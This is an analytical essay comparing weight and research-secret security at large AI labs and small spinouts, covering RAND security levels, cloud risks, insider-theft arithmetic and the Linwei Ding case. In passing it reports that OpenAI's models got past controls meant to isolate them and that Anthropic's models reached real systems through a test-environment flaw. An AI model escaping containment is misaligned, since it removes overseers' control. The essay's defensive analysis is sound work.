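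Anthropic expects the gap to be hard to close. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and each addition gives thieves another way in. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes determined attackers more capable. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company blocks other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as collecting its answers in bulk to train another model. A small lab with one provider and no product on sale avoids much of this, but it still faces the better-equipped attackers.

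### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both labs protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what a lab needs against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on cybersecurity did not match the risks they describe, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

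Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since outsiders cannot test whether the two-person rule holds or how quickly the security team answers an alarm. The true level could be higher or lower than the estimate.

The objection does little to help Anthropic on the main point, though, because the company conceded in both of its 2026 risk reports that it can't yet stop a state that targets it. The remaining dispute is whether it fully meets SL3 or falls a little short. An inspection with full access could settle that, and RAND's SL3 benchmark already calls for outside attack testing with that access. A lab that meets the benchmark therefore has test results and could publish a summary of them.

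The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because it rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have a comparable public rating.

### Why rich labs are still near level 3

The ratings fit poorly with the view that secrets are safest in large labs. Incumbents can afford far more than SL3 but have reached only roughly that level, and a spinout with $200 million could pay for the security team it requires. Three explanations are plausible, and they have different consequences for the argument about size.

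Neuberger's complaint suggests that the labs haven't spent enough on security. Nobody can check this directly without published budgets, but a company with more than $100 billion in hand can afford a security team, so any underspending would be a choice. The Gordon and Loeb model gives one reason why a lab might underspend, since a company of any size that counts only its own losses ignores the harm that a stolen model could do to everybody else.

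A more charitable explanation is that money can't buy SL4 or SL5 quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, made this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought, and that Google DeepMind had in effect admitted to being at the lowest level of its own security scale. He thought protection against the most capable states would take isolated data centres, intensive vetting and the government's help, and he urged labs to begin at once because the preparation would take years. The labs have since taken some steps in that direction, such as the CIA recruits and the tented offices, but his larger demands remain unmet two and a half years later.

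Long lead times are a good explanation for the absence of SL5 and explain part of the gap to SL4. They do little to excuse falling short of SL3, a benchmark that RAND published in 2024 and that rests mainly on staff, screening, access limits and layered defences.

The labs can also move faster when they see a reason to. In early December 2026, after AI companies made discoveries that threaten widely used encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should survive attacks by quantum computers. They now plan to switch in 2027, several years earlier than before (Ma 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Replacing encryption is mostly software work, so this doesn't show that a lab could put up a shielded building in a year. But it suggests that some of the labs' timetables reflect priorities more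 than engineering limits.

The remaining explanation, research speed, fits the evidence best. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can access. All of these can slow model development. Anthropic's spring effort shows the same conflict, since the company would not have needed a temporary campaign if security had always come first. It hardened its systems quickly once security could override research, and then most teams returned to their previous work.

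Anthropic has promised "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats, including insiders. Its deadline is the point at which its models can greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), judged that the company was not close to completing the full set of safeguards due by then. Because the deadline depends on what the models can do, faster research leaves the lab less time to prepare.

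A lab that cuts its researchers off from the internet may lose its lead to rivals that don't, but each lab would lose less ground if a rule bound them all. After its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them, OpenAI urged governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to require model developers to secure the systems they control. Neuberger also wants mandatory rules, and Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs.

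If the main obstacle to better security is that it slows research, more money and staff won't remove it, because a larger lab has more research to slow down. Incumbents would then be able to build much better security but wouldn't necessarily do so. If a regulator or a frightened board demanded it, an incumbent could reach SL4 sooner than a 43-person spinout, which would first have to hire a security department twice its own size. Without that demand, the incumbents' advantage over a well-funded spinout may be fairly small, and incumbents are the labs that foreign intelligence services most want to steal from.

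### Whether states can take the weights anyway

A fatalist could conclude from the December ratings that China can steal whatever it wants from any lab, large or small, so security spending beyond the level that stops criminals is a waste.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, argues that labs can protect their model weights. The file's large size and the small number of people who need to read it support his argument. Neither helps protect algorithmic insights, so his argument is much weaker for those.

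Imperfect protection can still be worth buying. Getting past SL3 takes something like an OC4 operation, and the leading cyber powers can mount hundreds of those. A lab at SL4 would stop most of them, so a state would usually need an OC5 operation, which can have a budget a hundred times larger. Even a very rich government can attempt only a few OC5 operations at once, so it would have to decide which company's secrets justified one.

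The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. Attacks that once took a state's budget may soon be within reach of smaller groups, so a lab that does not improve its defences could stop fewer attackers each year.

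## How small spinouts protect themselves and where they fall short

A well-funded spinout could copy most of the controls that Anthropic has described, but outsiders can hardly tell whether any spinout has done so. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop don't appear to publish anything like Anthropic's risk reports. The public record consists of little more than a few job advertisements, one published policy and some press reports about secrecy. This isn't evidence of weak security, because a careful lab has good reasons to keep its defences private, and a company that is a few months old may not have written about them yet.

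### What the spinouts have made public

Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed the most about its security. Its job advertisement *Infrastructure Engineer, Security* is for someone to run the security systems underneath its models. The engineer would divide up the network, control logins for people and programs, manage secret keys, encrypt research data and review researchers' designs for weaknesses. The company calls the role "evergreen", meaning that it always accepts applications but may have no opening at a given moment.

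A second advertisement, from Thinking Machines Lab, is for a security engineer who would work inside its product and research teams. The version posted on 5 August, *Software Engineer Security* (2026), offers $350,000 to $475,000 a year. At the top of that range, salaries alone for the two dozen people on RAND's SL3 team would cost $11.4 million a year, somewhat more than the $9.6 million assumed so far.

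Thinking Machines also invites outsiders to report security flaws in its systems. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the company accepts encrypted reports and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. It doesn't pay for reports, so some skilled researchers will spend their time elsewhere. The policy sensibly bars outsiders from phishing, other tricks on staff, and physical break-ins, but this means volunteers won't test the attacks through people that worried RAND's experts most. The company doesn't appear to advertise a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of security controls that business customers often ask to see.

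Thinking Machines' product Tinker may matter more than the company's policies. It lets customers train models on the company's servers without handling the weights directly. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* includes a guess that 90 per cent of the researchers who do further training on finished models at the leading developers run their scripts on machines that can read the weights. With an interface like Tinker, a malicious script or a stolen login would no longer give direct access to the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for this kind of guarded access, which a spinout has now built and put on sale. It is not publicly known whether Thinking Machines' own researchers work through Tinker.

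Safe Superintelligence is known for secrecy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, as quoted by lennxa, that the company discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn. It also told candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before an interview. CTech found no sign on the company's Tel Aviv office.

These habits have some value against spies. A foreign agency has to find out who works at the lab before it can bribe or befriend a researcher, and a candidate without a phone can't record the interview. The habits do nothing to stop a hacker who is already on the network. CTech also reported that many of the staff work from home, where the Faraday cage offers no protection and the lab can't easily control who overhears them. The spot checks of workspaces that are part of ISL3 are also hard to carry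 out in somebody's house.

Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver started in London, was ten months old and had no product in September, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*. There seems to be no public information about its security. Silver gave six people the title of cofounder. Fortune (2026) reported that four are his former DeepMind colleagues and one is a former head of research at another AI company. The sixth came from an investor. None of them seems to have been hired for security, though the company may well have security staff who are not cofounders.

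Discovery Loop's public statements are about its research, hiring and funding, and Dean does not mention security in the seed round announcement. The company's protections may be strong or weak.

### What a small lab can rent

A lab of 43 people can't build a guarded data centre, but it can rent machines in one. It can also buy several other parts of a security programme from vendors, who spread the fixed cost over many customers. This considerably weakens the argument that large labs have an advantage because of their scale, though a small lab always has to do some of the work itself.

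A small spinout's largest purchase is the cloud data centre. The lab pays a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to use computers in its buildings, and the provider supplies the fences, guards, cameras, locked racks and technicians and maintains the lowest layers of software. This gives the lab most of the physical protection its weights need at SL2 and SL3, and keeps them out of its office. An ordinary commercial data centre doesn't have the continuous radio shielding of the Red Zones in the SL5 draft standard. The lab also still chooses the settings that determine who gets in, so it has to require hardware keys, block outbound traffic and limit how many people may use the weights. Physical security doesn't protect a storage folder that an engineer leaves open to the internet.

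Encrypted computing, which the industry calls confidential computing, reduces how much the lab has to trust the provider. Most companies already encrypt files on disk and while sending them, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in its memory before it can use it. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy the memory. With confidential computing, the protection works in stages:

1. The chip sets aside a region of memory that the machine's operator can't read.
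2. It produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running in that region.
3. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
4. Only then does the server release the key that decrypts the weights, inside the protected region.

Confidential computing encrypts memory while a program runs, so an administrator at the cloud company who copies the memory should get only scrambled data. RAND recommends it for protecting weights in use, and the SL5 draft standard requires chips that support a strict version of it. The lab still has to guard the keys and decide which programs to approve. If it approves a research program that can write the weights to an ordinary disk, the chip won't stop the program from doing so.

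A small lab can hire a firm whose analysts monitor records from its laptops and cloud accounts around the clock. This meets RAND's SL2 requirement for a team on call without the roughly ten people the lab would need to keep two analysts on duty at all times. The firm's analysts recognise common attacks but don't know the lab's research, so someone at the lab has to be able to tell whether a researcher copying a large file at midnight is stealing it or working to a deadline. That person also needs the authority to stop an expensive training run.

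Device management is cheaper and simpler. One administrator uses a subscription service to encrypt every laptop, install updates, block unapproved programs and wipe lost machines. This service provides the encrypted disks of ISL2 and the company-managed laptops of ISL3. Since vendors usually charge per device, a small lab pays little more per person than a large one. The service can't stop an employee from photographing the screen or talking about a training recipe outside work.

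Finally, a spinout can pay an outside team to test its security by attacking it. For the kind of test SL3 requires, it can hire a team by the project as easily as an incumbent can, but testers who qualify for SL4 are much harder to find. Either way, the lab has to fix the weaknesses the test exposes.

AI is making some security work cheaper. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites founders of startups that use AI models to find flaws in their own systems. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which sells computing infrastructure, said the models partly replaced expensive outside consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said of continuous monitoring, "Before it wasn't worth it — now it is." Attackers can use the same models, though. Neither company is a research spinout, and a spinout that checks its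 code with one of the strongest models is sending that code to a competitor, because the incumbents own those models.

With all five services, a spinout could meet much of the technical side of SL3. It would still have to screen its staff, limit who may use the weights, decide what people may discuss outside the company, and remove access the day someone leaves. These tasks don't need a large budget, but they do need someone with the time and authority to enforce them.

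### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

Each service a spinout rents adds people who might gain access to its secrets. The cloud company's technicians work next to the machines that hold the weights, the monitoring firm reads the lab's logs, and the device-management service can install software on every laptop. Large labs have the same problem, and the most detailed public argument about it concerns Anthropic.

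In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to withstand corporate espionage, but Claude runs in ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to take Claude's weights, they could change the access logs or send a new copy of the model to a machine of their choice, and Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof records that would catch them. A competent team with the machine to itself could then read the weights out of the machine's memory. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to prevent this, and that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

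Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that Habryka's scenario lay outside the policy. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic had amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from its promise, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's pressure.

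The argument then depended on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders at Anthropic. Habryka thought nearly every reader would take the word to mean Anthropic's employees. A definition that includes cloud staff would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, according to an estimate in the thread, while readers he had asked expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He had been thinking only of people with that access, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to the systems instead.

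Under Karnofsky's clarification, the strength of Anthropic's promise depends on whether a cloud executive counts as an insider. If so, Anthropic can keep the promise while doing nothing about that executive, but the promise is much weaker than it sounds. If not, the promise is as strong as it sounds, and Anthropic has to stop people who own the building and the machines. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic does stop partner staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights.

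Some technical evidence supports that. Amazon designed Nitro, the system underlying its cloud servers, so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is good evidence that a rogue technician couldn't read the data, but it is weaker evidence against Habryka's scenario, in which the company itself decides to cheat, because whoever builds and runs the hardware can also change it. The SL5 draft standard also notes that makers of commercial AI chips don't promise protection against physical attack.

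Habryka's argument is weaker on how likely the theft is. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it, and a chance of about 6 per cent that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. Critics answered that the theft would be a serious crime and would permanently damage a cloud company's business, and Karnofsky doubted that such teams exist. Habryka's counterexample was Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years despite the legal danger. The 6 per cent figure is a guess, but it would not be a small risk for a company's most valuable file.

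Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also requires the company's Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Another clause, which bears directly on the cloud partners, says that developers bound by an industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That makes sense for public safety, since a rival that stole the model would have to follow the same rules, but shareholders might disagree.

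### What size changes for a lab that rents

A large lab usually rents from more cloud companies than a spinout does, because it may need more chips than one provider has and its customers want the model in many regions.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of getting the weights through the lab's own staff and systems, and a 1 per cent chance through each provider. If the risks are independent, the total for a lab with N providers is

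1 − 0.95 × 0.99^N

A spinout with one provider has a risk of 5.95 per cent, while an incumbent with three has a risk of 7.8 per cent. To match the spinout, the incumbent has to cut its own 5 per cent risk to about 3 per cent. It may well manage that, given how much more it can spend, but on these numbers its first improvements only make up for its extra providers. Providers are also unlikely to be equally risky in practice. Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's, and a weak provider would add more than 1 per cent to a lab's risk.

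A large lab can check more of what it rents. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes an infrastructure security team that covers hardware, firmware (the basic software built into a device), several clouds and data centres, and the storage of model weights. A spinout with one or two security engineers will mostly have to accept the provider's certificates. A large lab also has enough influence over suppliers to ask for separate halls, better logs or an inspection, while a spinout usually gets the standard contract.

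Large labs and spinouts may both rent computing power from a competitor. Safe Superintelligence develops its models on Google's own AI chips, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2025), and Google makes the Gemini models. Anthropic also rents from Google. A spinout has fewer alternatives if it loses confidence in its provider, because it may have no second supplier and moving a research programme to different chips can take months.

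Large labs also use many more outside firms for other work. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models their jobs didn't cover, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no model weights. In separate incidents that Anthropic reported in July, its models reached real computer systems because of a mistake in a test environment that another company ran. A lab of 43 people probably has fewer such arrangements and should be able to list them all more easily.

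### Where being small helps and where it hurts

Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable have nothing on sale, so they could in principle keep their weights off the internet. That advantage shrinks as a company succeeds. Thinking Machines already has paying customers using its servers, and Discovery Loop has begun to share early results with a few companies.

A new lab also avoids the forgotten accounts and half-retired software that build up over years. Dean says that Discovery Loop's custom-built systems give it complete control over how people and agents write code and when and where experiments run. If the lab records all of that in one place, it can see much more of its own activity than a company with dozens of overlapping tools. The founders are also unusually qualified to build such systems. Discovery Loop says they created or led projects including the Google File System and the Spanner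 database.

Flaws in homemade software are more likely to go unnoticed, however. Thousands of companies use the popular tools, and their engineers find and report many of the flaws. Only 43 people use Discovery Loop's tools, and they built the first versions within days. At SL4 the tools would still have to pass a thorough review. The AI agents that improve the company's systems add another risk. Each one needs permission to read or change something, so the company may have far more accounts that a thief could take over than it has staff.

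Founders who already know their colleagues can judge them in ways a paid background check can't. Silver had worked with four of Ineffable's new cofounders for years, and the four founders of Discovery Loop have decades of shared work. This knowledge covers only the first few people. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of its launch and held more than 400 interviews before it had an office, mostly at a café. An hour of conversation can show whether someone is clever and pleasant, but a planted candidate would be both. Dean doesn't say whether the company also ran formal checks. A café is also a poor place for researchers to compare techniques, because an eavesdropper needs to hear very little of a good idea to benefit from it.

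Familiarity does not prevent a bitter departure either. In January 2026 Thinking Machines dismissed its chief technology officer, a cofounder. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the chief executive, Mira Murati, told staff the reason was "unethical conduct". Woo and Palazzolo, in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, cite a source who said he was dismissed for poor performance and talking to competitors. Gizmodo reported that people close to the company alleged he had shared confidential information with rivals, but nobody has publicly substantiated that. OpenAI rehired him at once. It said that it did not share the concerns and that he had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving.

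Whether or not the allegation is true, the case shows how much a small lab can lose in a day. Two more researchers left for OpenAI with him. A cofounder in charge of technology presumably knows nearly everything the company knows, and no exit procedure can make him forget it. A larger company could have divided that knowledge among several people.

The lack of specialist staff is probably the most serious gap. At Thinking Machines, one advertised job covers network design, logins, keys, research data and design reviews, any of which could occupy a team at an incumbent. At the other three labs, the public record doesn't show whether anybody does this work full time. If a founder does it between experiments, the rented services will still run, but wrong settings may go unnoticed.

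Shared offices may be another problem, because a startup in one doesn't choose the cleaners, the neighbours or the other people with a key, and it can't rebuild the walls. There is no public evidence that any of the four spinouts shares its office with another company. Any that does could reduce the risk cheaply by keeping all secret work on remote servers and nothing on paper, but it could not meet ISL5, which requires secure premises.

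Small spinouts are also under pressure to show results. Safe Superintelligence says its business model leaves safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". That claim is more credible than most because the company has billions of dollars and no product. But if a lab with enough money for two years stops research for three months to tighten its security, it loses an eighth of the time it has to impress its next investors. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, kept paying for its existing products during its security effort this spring.

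## How the risk from insiders changes with headcount

A small lab can't buy as much protection as a large one, but fewer people are in a position to betray it. That advantage could matter a lot, because an insider already has a badge and a login and so bypasses most of the defences that money buys. The size of the advantage depends on how many people can reach each secret, which may be far fewer than the lab employs.

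### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that each person with access to a secret has a chance p of stealing it in a given year. The chance that one person doesn't steal it is 1 − p. If n people have access and each decides independently of the others, the chance that nobody steals it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the chance that a given employee will steal secrets in a given year. With an invented value of 0.1 per cent, and assuming employees act independently, a lab of 50 people has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one theft a year, and a lab of 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance. This chance grows almost in proportion to headcount while it is low, then levels off near 100 per cent. The expected number of thefts keeps rising, to five a year at 5,000 people.

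However, n counts people with access, not employees, and a large lab can choose how many people get access.

| Lab | People with access (n) | Yearly chance per person (p) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 staff, all with access | 40 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 50 staff, all with access | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 staff, all with access | 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 staff, 50 with access | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
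| 5,000 staff, 50 with access, and an insider programme | 50 | 0.05% | 2.5% |

A lab of 5,000 that lets only 50 people reach a secret has the same risk as a lab of 50. The last row assumes that the large lab also halves p through repeated screening and software that monitors for unusual behaviour. The large lab then has a 12 per cent chance of a theft over five years, compared with 18 per cent for a 40-person lab where everyone has access. Without access limits, the large lab would need a p of about one in 125,000 to match the small one, which no screening programme is likely to achieve.

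A lab's n also has to include any contractor, system administrator or supplier employee who can open the files. Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated" insider likewise depends on access. If a 40-person lab gives ten people at a monitoring firm full control of its laptops, its n is 50.

### Where the formula is too simple

People don't all have the same p. Someone who has just lost a promotion or accepted a job at a rival is a much greater risk than a contented colleague. If 49 people each have a chance of 0.01 per cent and one angry person has a chance of 5 per cent, the group's risk is 5.5 per cent, slightly more than if all 50 had the group's average chance. Nearly all of that risk comes from the angry person, so a manager who spots them does more to reduce it than one who tightens the rules for everyone.

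Insiders may not act independently, in which case thefts would come in clusters. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that a state's intelligence officers could recruit agents at every level of an organisation while its hackers attack the network.

In an invented example, a foreign agency targets a lab in one year out of ten. Each person's chance of stealing is 0.91 per cent in that year and 0.01 per cent in the other nine, so the average is still 0.1 per cent. With 5,000 people, the chance of a theft in a randomly chosen year is 45 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent if each person's chance were 0.1 per cent every year and independent of everyone else's. With 50 people, it only falls from 4.9 to 4.1 per cent. Assuming independence therefore greatly raises the estimate for the large lab but hardly changes the one for the small group. But in a year when it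 is targeted, even the group of 50 has a 37 per cent chance of containing a thief.

Court cases are a poor guide to p because they leave out thefts that nobody noticed and include suits that companies bring for other reasons. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies have turned to trade secret suits as a weapon against competitors and former employees, because competition for engineers is fierce and AI has little other legal protection.

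### What worried RAND's experts most

The best available evidence on how insiders might leak research know-how is expert opinion. In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for their study of algorithmic insights. Ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. Before the workshop, the participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

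For each method of attack, the experts judged whether attackers at each of the five operational capacities could carry it out, and whether the defences at each security level would stop them. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores for attack and defence. Where the attack scored well above the defence, they adjusted the security level.

The experts considered human intelligence their highest-priority threat and highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 amateurs to the top state agencies. Their near-unanimity about insiders carries some weight because they disagreed sharply about shielded rooms and lost productivity. But three of the 20 were specialists in human intelligence, and only one was an AI researcher, the group that would have to work under the rules. Their scores also can't be used to estimate p, because they judged what was possible, not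 how often it happens.

A spy may train a candidate for years before the candidate applies for a job. Blackmail often begins when a spy asks an employee for a small favour that seems harmless. The spy then explains that the favour was a crime and threatens to report it unless the employee does more.

Elicitation, which means drawing out information in ordinary conversation, can work on loyal employees. For example, someone at a conference dinner asks a friendly technical question, and a researcher who enjoys the subject answers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers work in an open culture and may not know which details are secret. The chance p that a given employee leaks should therefore be higher for insights than for model weights, which nobody gives away by accident in conversation. Background checks do little about this risk, since the people who leak this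 way are honest. In a small lab where everyone knows everything, any employee could give away any secret.

### Keeping n at 50 in a lab of 5,000

A large lab benefits from giving only a few people access to a secret only if its limits on access hold. Compartments enforce those limits, and they are harder to get around at each higher RAND insight level.

At ISL3, the login system automatically enforces each compartment's access list on every connected machine, and administrators get special powers only briefly and for a stated task. Monitoring software raises an alarm if, for example, someone keeps copying from several compartments into one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that defence contractors and other regulated firms already work this way, so a large AI lab could too. Administrators are the weak point because they may still be able to open files in compartments they don't belong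 to.

At ISL4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, so a person with complete control of one compartment's servers sees only encrypted data from the others. The operating system labels every file derived from a secret and blocks anyone from writing it to an unapproved place. The lab marks each copy and may also plant slightly altered versions of a training recipe to see which one leaks.

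Requiring two people to approve access cuts the risk further. If 50 people have access and p is 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least two of them are thieves in the same year is about 0.12 per cent, roughly one fortieth of the chance that at least one is. The two would also have to find each other. If a foreign agency recruits in bursts, as in the example above, the chance of at least two thieves rises to 0.76 per cent, and the agency can introduce them. If people approve requests as a favour, a single thief can still get access.

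At ISL5, only people with a government clearance or something equivalent can see the protected insights, and people who transfer between the top compartments may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Requiring clearance could limit access to one country's citizens, which would seriously hurt labs that recruit internationally.

Simple arithmetic supports the ISL5 ban on belonging to two of the top compartments at once. If a lab divides 5,000 people into 100 compartments of 50, each compartment has a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent. If everyone belongs to three compartments, each has 150 members and a risk of 13.9 per cent. Transfers have a similar effect because people remember what they learned. If ten of the 50 move on every year and ten newcomers replace them, after five years 100 people know the secret or an older version of it, and the risk is 9.5 per cent, even though the access list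 still has 50 names.

AI assistants can also bypass the access list. An assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may reveal part of a secret method to someone who isn't allowed to open the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, demonstrated by researchers in 2025, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects. Fortune (2026) raised the same concern about intelligence agencies, where an assistant trained on every secret would undo the rule that analysts see only what they need. A lab that trains its in-house assistant on all its research may again have an n of 5,000 without changing any permissions.

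### Why research resists compartments

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas. A new model architecture may work only with a particular training method, and the best mix of data may depend on both. Suppose a lab has 100 useful techniques and any two might work well together, which gives 4,950 pairs to consider. If the lab splits the techniques into ten compartments of ten, only 450 pairs fall within a single compartment. Nobody knows both techniques in the other 91 per cent of pairs. In practice many pairs would be worthless and a good manager might guess some of the rest, but a lab can't tell in advance which ones matter.

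Participants in the RAND workshop counted knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight, and a team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them at great expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ISL5 ban on belonging to several compartments "particularly challenging" for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from different fields.

A large lab can soften the conflict by tightly restricting access to only the few techniques that work in almost any model and will stay valuable for years, and leaving the rest open to its research staff. Build systems can assemble the secret parts of a training job only when it runs, so most engineers never have the whole recipe. A few people still have to see how everything fits together. If ten people do, the chance that at least one of them steals the recipe in a given year is 1 per cent, compared with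 3.9 per cent in a 40-person lab where everyone knows it.

### How much one person can take

The formula counts every theft equally, but someone who leaves a 40-person lab may know nearly all of its secrets, as Thinking Machines Lab's departed technology chief presumably did. In a 5,000-person lab that limits what each employee can see, a departing employee knows perhaps 1% of the lab's secrets.

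If the large lab divides its secrets among 100 separate compartments of 50 people, neither lab is clearly safer. The 40-person lab has a 3.9 per cent chance each year of losing all its secrets at once. The large lab loses about five compartments in an average year, or 4.9 per cent, so the average share lost is about the same. But the large lab loses some secrets almost every year and practically never loses them all, while the small lab goes about 25 years on average before losing everything at once.

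Whether insiders pose a greater risk to a large lab or a small one depends on the secret. A training recipe is worth much more complete than in pieces, so a large lab can protect most of its value by dividing it among employees. If a single technique is dangerous on its own, the large lab's steady leaks are worse, unless the lab guards that technique more closely than the others.

A bribed researcher at the small lab can hand over all of its secrets, while one at the large lab can hand over only those in one compartment. Spies therefore have reason to put more effort into each person at the small lab, and the chance that any one employee there steals secrets may be higher than 0.1 per cent. But early employees usually own a meaningful part of a startup, so stealing from it would reduce their own wealth. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

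### Two ways of vetting people

Founders can judge former colleagues in ways that a background check can't. But a background check also works on people the founders don't know, and it is better at finding things a friend wouldn't ask about, such as false qualifications, debts, or a second job with a foreign company.

Founders also know too few of their staff well for acquaintance to change the total much. In a lab of 40, for example, the founders might know ten people well enough that each has a p of only 0.01 per cent, while the other 30 are ordinary hires at 0.1 per cent. The lab's yearly risk is then 3.1 per cent, not much below the original 3.9. Formal screening that halved p for all 40 would instead reduce the risk to 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever most of the staff are strangers to the founders. A small lab can buy such checks, so it has little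 reason to rely on friendship alone.

When a large lab grows fast, its employees know each other even less well. Anthropic added a net of about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At least four in five of its employees have therefore been there for less than two years, and many of them have managers who are nearly as new. Formal screening can keep up if the company pays for enough of it and repeats it often.

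Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of vetting. No study appears to have measured how well either works in AI labs, so the closest thing to a test is the cases that have reached court.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. By early 2023 Ding was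 running his own company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Linwei Ding didn't yet have a plan to steal secrets when Google hired him in 2019, so neither a background check nor a founder's good opinion of him could have revealed one then. Repeated screening had a better chance, since for most of 2023 he was both a Google employee and the head of a Chinese company.

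The case also counts against the idea that someone who leaves a large company knows only a small part of its secrets. One engineer collected material in seven categories of trade secret. Google was large enough to divide access to these secrets among its staff, but it evidently didn't restrict access tightly enough to stop him, and a small lab might have lost no more than Google did.

Colleagues didn't expose him either. Google learned of his other job three days after he resigned on 26 December 2023, when it heard that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company searched his network history only after that and found uploads made between about 19 and eight months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). An alarm on large transfers to personal accounts might have caught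 him in 2022.

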